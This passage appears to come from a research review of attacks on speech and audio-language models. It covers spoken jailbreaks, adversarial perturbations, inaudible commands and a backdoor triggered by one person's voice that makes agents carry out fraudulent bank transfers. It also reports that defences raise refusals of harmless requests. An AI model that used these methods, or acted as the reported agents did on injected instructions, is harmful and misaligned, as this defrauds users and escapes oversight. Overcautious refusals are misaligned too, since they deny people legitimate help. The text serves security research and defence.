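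On AdvBench, GPT-4o Realtime complied with 44% of the requests when the story was given as text, 48% when it was spoken in a neutral voice and 58% when it was spoken in the most effective tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with 86% as text and 89% in the most effective tone. Speech helped noticeably on the first model and very little on the second, and choosing the best of five tones after testing somewhat overstates its benefit.

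The story seems to matter far more than the tone. When Yu and colleagues asked for the harmful content directly in a neutral voice, GPT-4o Realtime complied 1.0% of the time and Gemini 4.3%. An urgent voice raised these rates to 1.6% and 5.6%, a difference of only a few requests. When they repeated the story test with human speakers, an authoritative tone succeeded on two more requests out of 20 than plain speech did on each commercial model, which is too few to confirm the effect.

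The paper's abstract reports a 98.26% success rate on Gemini and attributes it to the narrative format. That figure comes from the experiment with 30 rounds of rewording, in which Yu and colleagues kept the most effective tone after each round. The same procedure with an ordinary voice reached 89.61%, and the story on its own reached 88.65%.

Qwen2.5-Omni behaved differently, complying with 99% of the written stories but at most 85% of the spoken ones. Only 13% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself or did both. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model handles long speech badly rather than that it is more cautious. The benefit of tone on this model is uncertain, because the paper reports 56% for the neutral voice in one table and 80% in another.

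### Perturbations, and who needs to be deceived

Early jailbreaks of speech-driven language models used gradients, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against DeepSpeech. The attacker now tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue.

In *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues attacked four models they had built at Amazon. With full access, they succeeded on more than 90% of the requests each model had originally answered safely. The perturbations they added to the speech averaged 62 to 68 dB below it, less than a millionth of its power. Random noise worked at most 7% of the time.

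Perturbations made on one of these models and tried on another succeeded between 0% and 20% of the time, and about 10% on average. Peri and colleagues also tried them on SpeechGPT, a public model from a different team, where they worked 6% to 10% of the time. Random noise worked 20% to 22% of the time, partly because it had three chances at each request while the transferred perturbation had one. The test provides no evidence that the perturbations work better than random noise on SpeechGPT.

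A year later, Djanibekov and colleagues reported similar white-box attacks on two open models, which succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni. Both models had refused all the same requests in plain speech and in speech with random noise.

Kang, Xu and Li designed AdvWave (2025) to make the added sound less suspicious. It first searches for audio tokens that get past the model's safety training, then shapes the waveform to sound natural, for example like a car horn in the background. In a version for closed models, another language model repeatedly rewords the request before a synthesiser speaks it. When Yu and colleagues ran that version for 30 rounds with an ordinary voice, it succeeded 84% to 89% of the time on GPT-4o Realtime, depending on the set of requests.

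Dingeto and colleagues point out that the harmful request remains audible in AdvWave. Anyone in the room would hear it, so a natural-sounding background hides little. Usually, as with SWhisper's jailbreaks, there is nobody to hide the request from. A perturbation 60 dB below the speech is interesting mainly because it shows how small a change can undo the model's safety training.

Imperceptibility matters again if someone else, such as a victim or a moderator, will hear the recording. Dingeto and colleagues designed their attack for that case. The listener hears a harmless sentence, "How's the weather today?", while the perturbation makes the model produce an unrelated, harmful answer. They imagine an attacker spreading such audio in a popular video.

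Their evidence that people would not notice the perturbation is weak. They asked six listeners only whether the recording sounded like the weather question, and all six said yes. The words were therefore still clear, but a listener could say yes and still hear loud noise behind them. The main experiments let the perturbation reach 20% of the maximum amplitude a file can hold, twice the louder limit in Sadasivan and colleagues' noise attacks. The listeners gave the same answer when the limit was 50%, so the question was a poor test of whether they heard a difference in noise.

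Dingeto and colleagues had full access to each model and fed it the sound as a file. They did not test whether the attack still works after video compression or when played through a loudspeaker. It is also unclear what the attacker would gain, because the harmful text would appear on the victim's device. The method might be more useful for getting a recording past a moderator, but that is untested.

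### What the two defences cost

A model can lower its attack success rate simply by refusing more often, so attack figures alone can make a model look better than it is. In the ten-model comparison without a defence, MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average success rate, at 5%, but it also refused 56% of the harmless requests. Voxtral-Small had the highest, at 54%, and refused 1% of them.

The first defence that Feng and colleagues tested is VoiceShield, a guard model built on Whisper. It checks each recording before the main model receives it and blocks those it classifies as malicious. This takes about 0.14 seconds. VoiceShield lowered the average success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. The average success rates include plain requests; for the five attacks alone, the rate fell from 28% to 19%.

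The guard stopped nearly all the text jailbreaks read aloud, probably because their wording is conspicuous. It did almost nothing against the 20 voices. By the repeated-tries formula, blocking half of the successful recordings at random would have lowered the success rate to about 26%. The rate stayed at 44.1%, so the guard must have missed nearly all of them. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard does not cover the range of ways people can speak. It may also be weaker in languages other than English, since most of the recordings were not in English.

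The second defence is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, including those about sensitive subjects. It lowered the average attack success rate to 6.4% and worked much better than the guard against varied voices. But the models then refused 46.1% of the harmless requests.

Most users would probably see lower refusal rates than these, because many of the harmless requests touch on subjects such as drugs, violence or fraud. One asks for a short story whose main character uses heroin. The models would rarely refuse a request for a recipe. Refusals would mostly affect novelists, nurses, teachers and others with ordinary reasons to ask about such subjects.

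The increase in refusals of harmless requests also varied by model. With the instruction, MiDashengLM's refusals of these requests rose only from 5% to 14%, while its average attack success rate fell from 32% to 11%. MOSS-Audio-8B's refusals rose from 12% to 59%. The instruction sometimes made attacks more successful. When the attacker buried a request among harmless tasks, the success rate on Voxtral-Small rose from 39% to 50%. A developer would need to test the instruction on the particular model before relying on it.

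### Cleaning the sound and repairing the model from inside

Peri and colleagues added random noise to every recording before it reached their models, much as Olivier and Raj had done with Whisper. Even noise 60 dB below the speech cut the attack success rate from above 90% to between 3% and 8%, and noise 30 dB below cut it to about 2% or less. They report little effect on the models' helpfulness. An adaptive attacker could still succeed, but less often and with a much louder perturbation.

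Djanibekov and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on Qwen2-Audio. Their weakest noise raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.6% to 7.3%, and their strongest raised it to 27.9%. Even their weakest noise was probably louder, relative to typical speech, than any that Peri and colleagues used, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The paper's own defence, SPIRIT, changes values inside the model while it is running. It compares the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce, for a clean recording and an attacked one to find the neurons that differ most, which are the most sensitive to the perturbation. It then replaces those neurons' values with the values from the clean recording, a technique called activation patching.

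The best versions of the defence stopped up to 99% of the attacks. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language model barely changed the quality of Qwen2-Audio's ordinary answers, which scored 6.80 out of 10, compared with 6.77 without a defence. The word error rate rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.2%.

Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety and usefulness in different set-ups. For safety, they patched in values from the original, unattacked recording. The model had refused every such recording, so restoring enough of those values should bring the refusal back almost automatically. A real defender does not have the original and would have to estimate it with noise-removal software, which the researchers used to measure usefulness but not safety.

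The practical version may still work. Noise removal alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, although it lowered the quality score to 6.28. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence or try to get around it. SPIRIT also triples the computation needed to run the model.

Djanibekov and colleagues scored safety by searching replies for signs of compliance, so a nonsensical reply counted as safe. Another version of their defence, which adds a constant to certain activations in the audio encoder, also stopped many attacks, but with it the model got 86% of the words wrong on ordinary speech.

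Noise removal and patching do little against attacks that use stories or unusual voices, because those recordings contain no perturbation. Activation steering is better suited to them in principle, because it pushes the model's activations towards refusal whatever the form of the attack. One such method, SARSteer (Feng et al., 2025), finds the direction to push by comparing activations for harmful requests with activations for the same kind of request plus a refusal. Pushing too hard would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests as well.

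Developers can also retrain the model through adversarial training, in which they generate attacks during training and teach the model to refuse them. According to Feng and colleagues, a 2025 study by a team that included some of the SpeechGuard researchers found that adversarial training made a speech model safer than ordinary safety training did. Feng and colleagues left steering and adversarial training out of their ten-model comparison, so its figures for needless refusals cover only the guard and the written instruction.

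## Why widely used open models attract vulnerability research

Researchers have aimed the attacks described so far at a fairly small group of models.

| Case | Open models | Closed models and commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks on recognisers | DeepSpeech, Kaldi, Lingvo, a WaveNet-based recogniser | Google Assistant and Home, Cortana, Amazon Echo, Siri, IBM's transcription service |
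| Garbling, muting and redirecting | Whisper in most sizes, wav2vec 2.0 | None as an intended target |
| Noise through the air | Qwen2-Audio | Models from Google and OpenAI |
| Instructions hidden in recordings | PandaGPT and 13 others, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice | Hosted Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small |
| Ultrasound and near-ultrasound | None | Siri and other phone assistants, GLM-4-Air, GLM-4-Voice, DeepSeek, Grok-4, Qwen-Omni-Turbo |
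| Low-frequency interference | Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, StepAudio2 Mini | GPT-audio-mini, Gemini-3.5-flash |
| Spoken jailbreaks | Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Llama-Omni and a comparison of ten, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Small | GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

This is a convenience sample. Researchers tested models they could easily get, without trying to represent what people use. Alibaba's Qwen models appear in five of the seven rows. The last column contains fewer closed models than it seems to, because some of the services, such as the one for Voxtral-Mini, run models with public weights.

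### Gradients, cost and memory

The most obvious reason to choose an open model is that computing gradients requires access to its parameters. Chen and colleagues justify assuming this access by pointing out that many companies publish their models or closely related ones.

Access to gradients doesn't seem to fully explain why researchers study open models. If it did, attacks that don't need gradients should target closed models about as often as open ones. The ultrasound attacks fit this prediction, because they exploit the microphone and mostly targeted commercial phones and speakers. But Feng and colleagues compared jailbreaks on ten models as black boxes, without using their parameters, and still chose only open ones.

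Cost and control are probably also reasons to study open models. One attack with 20 voices used 2,000 recordings. Testing all of them on ten models, with no defence and then with each of two defences, requires up to 60,000 replies. A team that runs its own copies of the models pays only for computing time, and no provider can suspend its account halfway through.

Researchers who need gradients also tend to use small models, because computing gradients takes much more memory than running the model. The 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested had between two and nine billion parameters. Even on the smallest, Gemma-3n, a ten-minute clip took nearly 90 gigabytes of memory, and they could not test longer clips on their hardware. The record of white-box attacks therefore contains little evidence about very large models.

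### A model that stays the same

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a downloaded model years later because the model doesn't change. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, as apparently happened with Siri in 2019. Two of the Mistral services that Chen and colleagues attacked have names ending in "latest". Companies usually give that label to their current version, so somebody who repeats the test next year may be testing a different model.

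Hosted models may also have filters that outsiders can't inspect. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Qwen2-Audio with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on ordinary questions about speech, sounds and music. Gemini did not properly answer some of them for safety reasons, which reduced its test set by about a fifth. When an attack on such a service fails, a researcher may not know whether the model resisted it or a filter stopped it.

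A fixed model does not guarantee repeatable results, however. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes trouble reproducing published scores even for fully open models. Research teams count word errors differently, and scores depend heavily on the instructions given to the model and on the randomness setting. Moonshot therefore released software that tests several models in the same way, including Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. Such tools make comparisons fairer, but they also make the supported models the easiest choice for the next study.

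### Adoption, baselines and terms of use

A flaw in a popular model can affect more people, which gives researchers a reason to look for one. Whisper's errors can affect models trained on its transcripts as well as the programs that use it directly. Moonshot's team collected about 13 million hours of audio to train Kimi-Audio and used Whisper large-v3 to identify the language and transcribe the English speech. An attacker who could make Whisper mistranscribe chosen recordings might therefore put false text into another model's training data, although none of the attacks described so far attempted this.

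Popularity seems to matter mainly when researchers are choosing among models they can download. Chen and colleagues name big consumer services as likely routes for hidden instructions but attacked none of them, so the number of people at risk can't be the main reason for choosing a target.

Researchers also return to the same models to compare new attacks with earlier ones. To show that a new attack is better than an old one, a team has to run both on the same target. The old attack usually comes with code and settings for a particular model, and running it on a different one can make the comparison unfair, as when the low-frequency team tried the sound that mutes Whisper on audio-language models. A team that stays with Whisper avoids this problem and adds another Whisper attack to the record.

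Terms of use may discourage tests of closed services, particularly if a company forbids attempts to get around its safeguards. Open licences remove that worry. Mistral AI released both Voxtral models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because teams don't publish papers about studies they decided not to run. Terms of use don't prevent all such research, since researchers have published attacks on services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and OpenAI.

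### Whisper's encoder in other models

Many audio-language models share parts, so testing 13 of them may not provide 13 independent pieces of evidence. Developers often connect Whisper's encoder to a language model and discard the decoder, which writes the transcript.

This practice goes back at least to *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023), which describes a model that joins the Whisper-large encoder to LLaMA, Meta's language model. Earlier work had found that Whisper's features also carry information about background sounds and emotion, although OpenAI had trained it only on speech. This made the encoder useful for much more than transcription.

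The technical reports for three later models describe how the developers reused it.

| Model | Where the encoder comes from | What happened to it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 | Alibaba's team lists its parameters as trainable |
| Voxtral Mini and Small | Whisper large-v3 | Mistral's team kept it fixed during the first pass of pre-training |
| Kimi-Audio, continuous features | Whisper large-v3 | Moonshot's team kept it fixed for about the first 20% of pre-training, then trained it with the rest |
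| Kimi-Audio, discrete tokens | A Whisper encoder with a codebook added | The tokeniser came from GLM-4-Voice, whose developers derived it from a speech recogniser |

Kimi-Audio processes sound with two encoders, both derived from Whisper, and GLM-4-Voice uses one of them. At least four of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues attacked contain an encoder derived from Whisper, so the results for those models are not fully independent.

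The models use Whisper's features differently, though. Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second of audio. Qwen2-Audio reduces these to 25, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio to 12.5, and the 2023 model to 2.5. Each model then passes the vectors to a language model with its own training.

### Does a weakness come with the encoder?

A weakness in Whisper's decoder can't carry over to a model that uses only the encoder. The muting attack depends on the decoder's end-of-text token, and Voxtral has a different decoder with a different vocabulary. This may be one reason the muting sound did little harm to audio-language models in the low-frequency team's tests.

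A weakness in the encoder could survive. Suppose an attacker computes a small perturbation *δ* on Whisper's original encoder, and a developer has since retrained that encoder for another model. The perturbation changes the retrained encoder's output by about

$$E'(x+\delta)-E'(x)\approx J\delta+(J'-J)\,\delta$$

Here *E′* is the retrained encoder. The table *J* lists how strongly each feature of the original encoder responds to each audio sample, and *J′* is the same table after retraining. The attacker chose *δ* to make the first term large. If retraining changed the encoder's responses only slightly, the second term is small and the perturbation still distorts the features.

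Distorted features may be enough to spoil an answer. To make the model write a particular sentence, the attacker also needs the new language model to process the distortion the same way the old one did. Attacks that only spoil the answer should therefore transfer more easily than attacks that control what it says.

In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) used only Qwen2-Audio's encoder to find a universal perturbation that steered the model towards chosen outputs across different recordings and speakers. This shows that Qwen2-Audio's encoder is a weak point, but not that the weakness was already present in Whisper.

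AudioHijack's partial transfer from Voxtral-Mini to Voxtral-Small bears more directly on inheritance. Chen and colleagues describe the two models' encoders as the same, and *Voxtral* (2025) reports that both have 640 million parameters and derive from Whisper large-v3. If Mistral trained the encoders further after the first pass, alongside two different language models, they would no longer be identical. The attack would then have survived some retraining, making the transfer better evidence for inheritance. But the models come from the same company and had similar training, so the encoder may not be the only reason for the transfer.

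Attacks on encoders can be very specific to the encoder used to prepare them. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested attacks on models that take in sound, video and text. Perturbations that targeted the encoder did the most damage but transferred poorly to other models. The paper compared features before and after the attack using cosine similarity, where 1 means the features still point in the same direction. Similarity fell to 0.50 on the encoder used to prepare the attack, compared with 0.75 on Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.70 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.62 on an older sound classifier. Any added noise would shift the features somewhat, so these numbers don't show how much of the attack itself carried over.

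Some attacks also depended on the recordings used to prepare them. One set of perturbations, prepared on a dataset of questions about music, succeeded 89% of the time on that dataset but only 2% and 25% of the time on two others.

Xie and colleagues found even less transfer to Whisper. They prepared perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, another open model, and tried them on Whisper small. Whisper's word error rate was about 4% without an attack, and each kind of attack raised it by an average of about half a percentage point or less. The researchers suggest that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch, and that its encoder can use clean sound on both sides of the three seconds under attack. Perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 also transferred better than those from HuBERT, although the two models have similar designs.

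These failures are good evidence against a weakness common to all speech models. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models built on Whisper's encoder inherit its weaknesses, because wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT do not contain Whisper's weights. Inheritance remains plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it directly by preparing perturbations on the original Whisper large-v3 encoder, then trying them on Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio, and on models with unrelated encoders for comparison. Testing copies of Kimi-Audio saved at different points in its training would show how quickly retraining removes the weakness.

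### A copy altered to react to one voice

Anyone can retrain an open model and publish the result, so attackers can tamper with the model itself as well as the sound it receives. They can add a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen output when a particular trigger appears. The model otherwise behaves normally, so a user may have no reason to suspect it.

Earlier audio backdoors usually reacted to a sound that the attacker had to get into the recording, such as birdsong, footsteps or an ultrasonic tone. *You Are the Trigger*, an October 2026 paper from a team at Imperial College London, describes altered versions of Whisper, NVIDIA's open recogniser Parakeet and Qwen2.5-Omni that react to one person's natural voice instead. The victim triggers the backdoor just by speaking, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use.

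The team trained each model in two stages, first to tell speakers apart better, then to produce the attacker's output for one target speaker while still transcribing everyone else. They used two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. All the test recordings were real and came from different recording sessions.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose voice appears in many public recordings. In the simplest attack, the model had to replace her words with "I am hacked". Whisper-medium did so for 90.2% of her test clips and 1.7% of clips from other people. Parakeet did so for 97.0% of her clips and none of the others. Whisper-medium's success rate was much lower for four other actors, between 50% and 68%, and varied considerably between training runs.

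People who sound like the target can also set off the backdoor. A Whisper-medium model trained to react to Naomi Watts gave the false output for 10.9% of clips from the speakers whose voices most resembled hers. Background noise and moderate echo weakened the attack only slightly. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies cut the average success rate for Dench to 53%, but the three training runs differed so much that this average means little.

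An operator might notice the attack from errors on ordinary recordings. On one set, the altered Whisper had a word error rate of 13.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model wrote the attacker's phrase for 26% of the same recordings, although none were of the target. Parakeet was damaged least, and its error rate rose by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of three test sets.

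A subtler version of the attack reversed the meaning of what the target said by adding or removing a negation, such as changing "didn't" to "did". This worked on 35% of the clips where such a change was possible. The result still reads like an ordinary transcript, so to notice the error, an editor would have to know what the speaker meant or listen to the recording again.

The team also trained models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcript, then passed the transcript to an agent with access to a simulated bank. Whisper-medium added the request 93.2% of the time. When it did, Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9% of cases and Claude Opus in 82.3%. Multiplying the two stages gives a rough overall success rate of 45% to 77%. The paper's abstract gives higher figures than its detailed results, with 96.9% for adding the request and at most 87.5% for the transfer.

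The agents received the altered transcript as their user's own instruction, so they had little reason to reject it. The team describes the trigger as invisible in the transcript, which is true of the voice, but anyone reading the transcript would see the request for money. The attack therefore works only if nobody checks the text before the agent acts. A real bank might also ask for confirmation.

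The attacker also has to get the altered model into use, for example as an insider at a company that adapts Whisper for its customers. Users could detect an altered copy passed off as the original by comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, with one published by the original developer. This check would not help with a model openly offered as an adapted version, because its weights are supposed to be different.

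### Repairing open models, and the copies left behind

The access that lets an attacker install a backdoor in a model also lets the model's owner remove it. When the Imperial team trained the altered Whisper-medium further on ordinary speech, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.3% or less for both voices they tried, even without recordings of the targets. A customer who can only send audio to a hosted service can't retrain the model this way.

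The backdoor was harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni, where one round of ordinary training lowered the attack's average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. For Watts, the backdoor disappeared only when the training data included her voice, and a real defender wouldn't know whose voice to include. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription worked as a defense at first, but the team restored the attack by including disguised recordings when they installed the backdoor.

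Access to a model's internals may also help a defender find an altered copy. After the two-stage training, the difference between the target's voice and other voices accounted for 72% of the variation along the main direction of the encoder's features, a pattern an inspector could look for. However, when the team installed the "I am hacked" backdoor without the first stage, it worked about as often, and the figure was under 1%. An attacker could therefore avoid this check by accepting a less accurate model and more false alarms.

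Openness helps attackers in two main ways. They can use a public model to prepare sounds for attacking a company's hosted copy, as Chen and colleagues did with Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. Developers also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A company can update a hosted service for everyone at once, but a muting sound made for an old version of Whisper inside a note-taking program will presumably keep working until somebody replaces that version.

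Researchers also have to decide whether to publish their attack code. Chen and colleagues released theirs, which lets defenders test new protections against the real attack but also gives attackers a ready-made tool. The SWhisper team withheld part of its code, which makes its results harder to check.

Keeping weights secret would make gradient attacks harder, but would do little against attacks that use stories, unusual voices or sounds that exploit the microphone, all of which have worked on closed models. Models that people already have can't be made secret again. Secrecy would probably help most where a company would otherwise run its commercial service on the same weights it gives away. Such a company could still publish a model and train a separate one for its service. That might prevent many targeted attacks from transferring, but it would be expensive and would protect less against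 attacks that garble the output.

### Why a longer list of attacks does not mean a weaker model

The number of published attacks on a model depends on how many researchers try, as well as on how easy the model is to attack:

$$\text{published attacks}\approx N\times p\times q$$

The number of published attacks on a model depends on how many attempts researchers make, how often those attempts succeed, and how often a success leads to a publication. Suppose 40 teams attack one model and a quarter succeed, while two teams attack another and both succeed. If every success leads to a paper, the first model has ten published attacks and the second has two, although an attempt on the second was four times as likely to work. For the same reason, a count of published attacks on Whisper or Qwen2-Audio doesn't show how easy either model is to attack. The number of attempts is usually unknown, because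 failed attempts are less likely to be published.

The Imperial team put the same backdoor into Whisper and Parakeet, and it worked at least as well on Parakeet. None of the earlier cases targeted Parakeet, so a reader judging by them might have thought it was safer than Whisper.

Success rates are biased too, because researchers usually develop an attack on one model and then try it on others. Chen and colleagues used Voxtral-Mini for most of their experiments on how AudioHijack works, and the low-frequency team used Qwen3-Omni to set the strength of its tones. A lower success rate on another model may mean that model is more robust, or only that nobody adjusted the attack for it.

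Testing the same attack on several models is more informative. In the low-frequency study, the two closed models lost about as much accuracy on audio questions as the four open ones, so there was no sign that they were more robust to this kind of interference. The ten-model jailbreak comparison is larger but includes no closed models. A company choosing between a well-studied open model and a closed one that few people have tested would need to run several attacks on both and put equal effort into adapting them to each.

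## What follows when a listener cannot hear the input

In April 2017, Burger King aired a television advert in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper. Phones and smart speakers around the United States began listing the burger's ingredients, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. The owners hadn't asked about the burger, but they could hear what had set off their devices and complain. Google stopped the advert from triggering devices in less than three hours, as NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug* reports, citing The Verge.

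If Burger King had hidden the question in the advert's music, the owners would have heard their assistant answer a question that nobody seemed to have asked. They might not have noticed a hidden command that needs no spoken answer, such as one that changes a setting.

### Objection, consent and the record

A listener who cannot hear a command cannot cancel it before the assistant acts or know afterwards what went wrong.

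Inaudible input also undermines consent. Someone who turns on an assistant in a meeting, and perhaps everyone else there, agrees to let it process the conversation, but they can't agree to sounds they don't know about. The law may offer little help even when everyone can hear the sound. *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (Roberts, 2017) called the company's advert outrageous but not illegal.

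Advertisers have already used sound that people can't hear. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, describes letters that US Federal Trade Commission staff sent in March 2016 to 12 developers whose apps appeared to contain code from the company SilverPush. The code could listen in the background for inaudible signals in television sound and log what people watched. The staff warned that failing to tell users might break the law. SilverPush said that US programmes did not carry the signals at the time. Disclosure is a sensible remedy when a company wants to obey the law, but an attacker won't tell users.

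How much anyone can reconstruct later depends on the attack and on what the service keeps.

| Attack | What people notice at the time | What they would hear on playing back the recording | What the transcript or reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ultrasonic speech | Usually nothing | A voice giving the command | The attacker's words |
| Echo-shaped change (AudioHijack) | Perhaps some echo | Perhaps some echo | A false reply, with no sign of its cause |
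| Sound that mutes Whisper | Possibly a short burst of static | The static, then all the speech | Nothing |
| Low-frequency tones | Nothing, unless the tones are very strong | Little or nothing on ordinary headphones | A wrong answer |

Near-ultrasound attacks leave the clearest evidence in a recording, because the microphone turns the command into ordinary speech. But a service that deletes recordings to protect privacy keeps only the transcript. If the attack targeted the recogniser, the attacker changed that transcript. If it targeted an audio-language model, there may never have been a transcript.

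### Where outside audio reaches an assistant

A meeting assistant takes in sound from every participant. Chen and colleagues give Zoom's AI Companion as an example, though they did not test it. People who attended can compare the summary with what they remember, but a colleague who reads only the summary can't.

A podcast may have no human listener to deceive. Someone who asks for a summary of a two-hour episode usually wants to avoid listening to it, so the attacker hardly needs to disguise the altered part. A video played aloud can also reach a device that the viewer isn't using. The University of Texas at San Antonio gives the example of a YouTube video that carries NUIT's near-ultrasonic commands. Voice messages are another route, since AudioHijack succeeded at least 75% of the time on Voxtral-Mini with ten-second recordings.

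A phone agent, a program that answers a company's calls, also has no human listening on the company's side, so a caller could play it a sound that any person would find strange. Traditional phone lines carry frequencies only up to about 3,400 Hz, so near-ultrasound wouldn't get through, but noise at speech frequencies might. The attack could harm the company, if the agent can issue refunds, or another customer, if the agent can access that customer's account.

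A driver can't safely read a transcript or an on-screen warning. Kingsley notes that DolphinAttack changed an Audi's navigation from close range.

Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. If a sound muted the recogniser, the draft might leave out an allergy. The altered Whisper that turned "didn't" into "did" would be more dangerous, because the note would still read normally. Only the doctor can correct the draft, while the visit is still fresh, and someone who reads the file a year later has no memory of it to check against. None of these attacks was tested on medical software, so nobody knows how likely such errors are.

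### Four kinds of harm

The first kind of harm is false information. The messages that Chen and colleagues put into a model's replies included a fake warning about an unusual login, with a link. A user has more reason to trust such a warning in the assistant's own reply than in a message from a stranger. False information can also cost people money even when the assistant has no access to their funds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for an AI to add a fake urgent request to its summary, asking for a supplier's payment details to be changed. The employee who read the summary would have sent the money.

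Actions through connected tools, such as the searches and downloads in AudioHijack, need no such help from the user. To disclose private data, the assistant usually has to read the data and then send it somewhere. An attacker who has the assistant read it aloud needs a microphone nearby, as in SurfingAttack.

The fourth kind is loss of service. The assistant may fall silent, refuse ordinary requests, never finish a reply or, as with Zhang and colleagues' low tones, give wrong answers.

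### Replies that do not end

A spoken reply, like a Whisper transcript, stops when the model chooses an end token. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng and colleagues searched for perturbations that make this choice unlikely. The length of a reply is a whole number and gives no useful gradient, so they used the expected length instead:

$$E[L]=\sum_{t=1}^{N} t\,p_t\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}(1-p_i)$$

Here *pₜ* is the probability that the model ends its reply at step *t* if it has not ended earlier, and *N* is the maximum length. If this probability were the same at every step and there were no maximum, the average length would be 1/*p*. A 0.5% chance of stopping at each step would give replies averaging 200 tokens, and a 0.1% chance would give 1,000. A small drop in this probability can therefore make a reply much longer.

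The attack made 84% of replies reach the token limit on Fun-Audio-Chat and 83% on Qwen2-Audio, about the same as on the smaller LFM2.5-Audio (87%). When Cheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that directly suppresses the end token, the rate fell from 84% to 12%. The other parts of the loss mainly kept the reply coherent. A language model compared the text of the attacked replies with the normal ones and rated the similarity 4.75 out of 5. The user therefore gets roughly the right answer, but in fragments separated by long silences.

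On LFM2.5-Audio, the average reply took almost five times as many tokens, while peak memory rose only from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes. The main harm is that each reply occupies the hardware for longer. Cheng and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens because they had little computing power, so the replies might have gone on much longer. An operator can also set a limit, or end a reply after several seconds of silence. Ending replies on silence looks promising against this attack, but they did not test it.

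They supplied the sound only as a file. Perturbations made on one model worked on another only 7% to 13% of the time, and MP3 compression weakened the attack. That is unsurprising given how faint the perturbation was. If they stored samples on the usual scale from −1 to 1, the perturbation could change each sample by at most about three of the smallest steps a 16-bit file can record. They report no listening test, but a change that small could plausibly be inaudible, and the background noise of a room would probably drown it out.

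An attacker without the model's parameters can use cruder methods. Cheng and colleagues also tried two that were designed to make text models write too much, and these reached the output limit between 29% and 48% of the time. They consider this success rate limited, but it is far better than their own perturbations did on unfamiliar models.

### One altered podcast

Suppose an attacker alters a podcast episode so that any assistant that processes it sends an email. The number of assistants that do so is

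$$n=N\times a\times s\times u$$

*N* is the number of listeners, *a* is the share whose assistant takes in the audio, *s* is the attack's success rate on those assistants, and *u* is the share of them allowed to send email without asking. The values below are invented.

Suppose the episode has 100,000 listeners and 1% of them have an assistant process it. The attacker made the sound for one model, which a tenth of these assistants use. The sound works on that model half the time, so *s* is 5%. If 10% of the assistants may send email unasked, the attack produces five emails. The table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at these values.

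| Factor | Low value | High value | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant takes in the audio | 0.01% | 10% | 0.05 to 50 |
| Attack succeeds | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5 to 50 |
| Assistant may act unasked | 1% | 30% | 0.5 to 15 |

The expected number of emails ranges from 0.0005, with all three factors at their low values, to 1,500, with all three at their high values.

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor that matters most is the most uncertain one, the share of assistants that take in the audio. That share could be tiny, because most people play a podcast without giving it to an assistant. But if a popular podcast app started summarising every episode automatically, it could suddenly rise to nearly all of that app's users. Nobody seems to have measured it.

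Researchers have measured success rates only for particular models, not across the mixture of assistants that real listeners use.

There is only a rough substitute for the last factor. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 27% to their calendars and 20% to financial accounts. The calendar attack needs access to both calendar and email, so by these figures it could affect at most 27% of consumers. The true share is probably much lower, because many agents with access have to ask before acting, and some don't process sound.

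The factors may also be correlated. If people who let an assistant process their podcasts also tend to give it wide permissions, multiplying two separate averages gives too low a number. And if the attacker only wants a false summary, the assistant needs no permission to act, so the last factor drops out and the attack in the example reaches 50 people instead of five.

### Events outside the laboratory

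An accident in January 2017 shows how the last factor can stop a command that has already reached many devices. Jim Patton, a San Diego television presenter, repeated a phrase about a girl who had ordered a doll's house through Alexa. BBC News' *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* says that this reportedly led Echo devices in some homes to try to order doll's houses, and that their owners complained, though nobody counted the devices.

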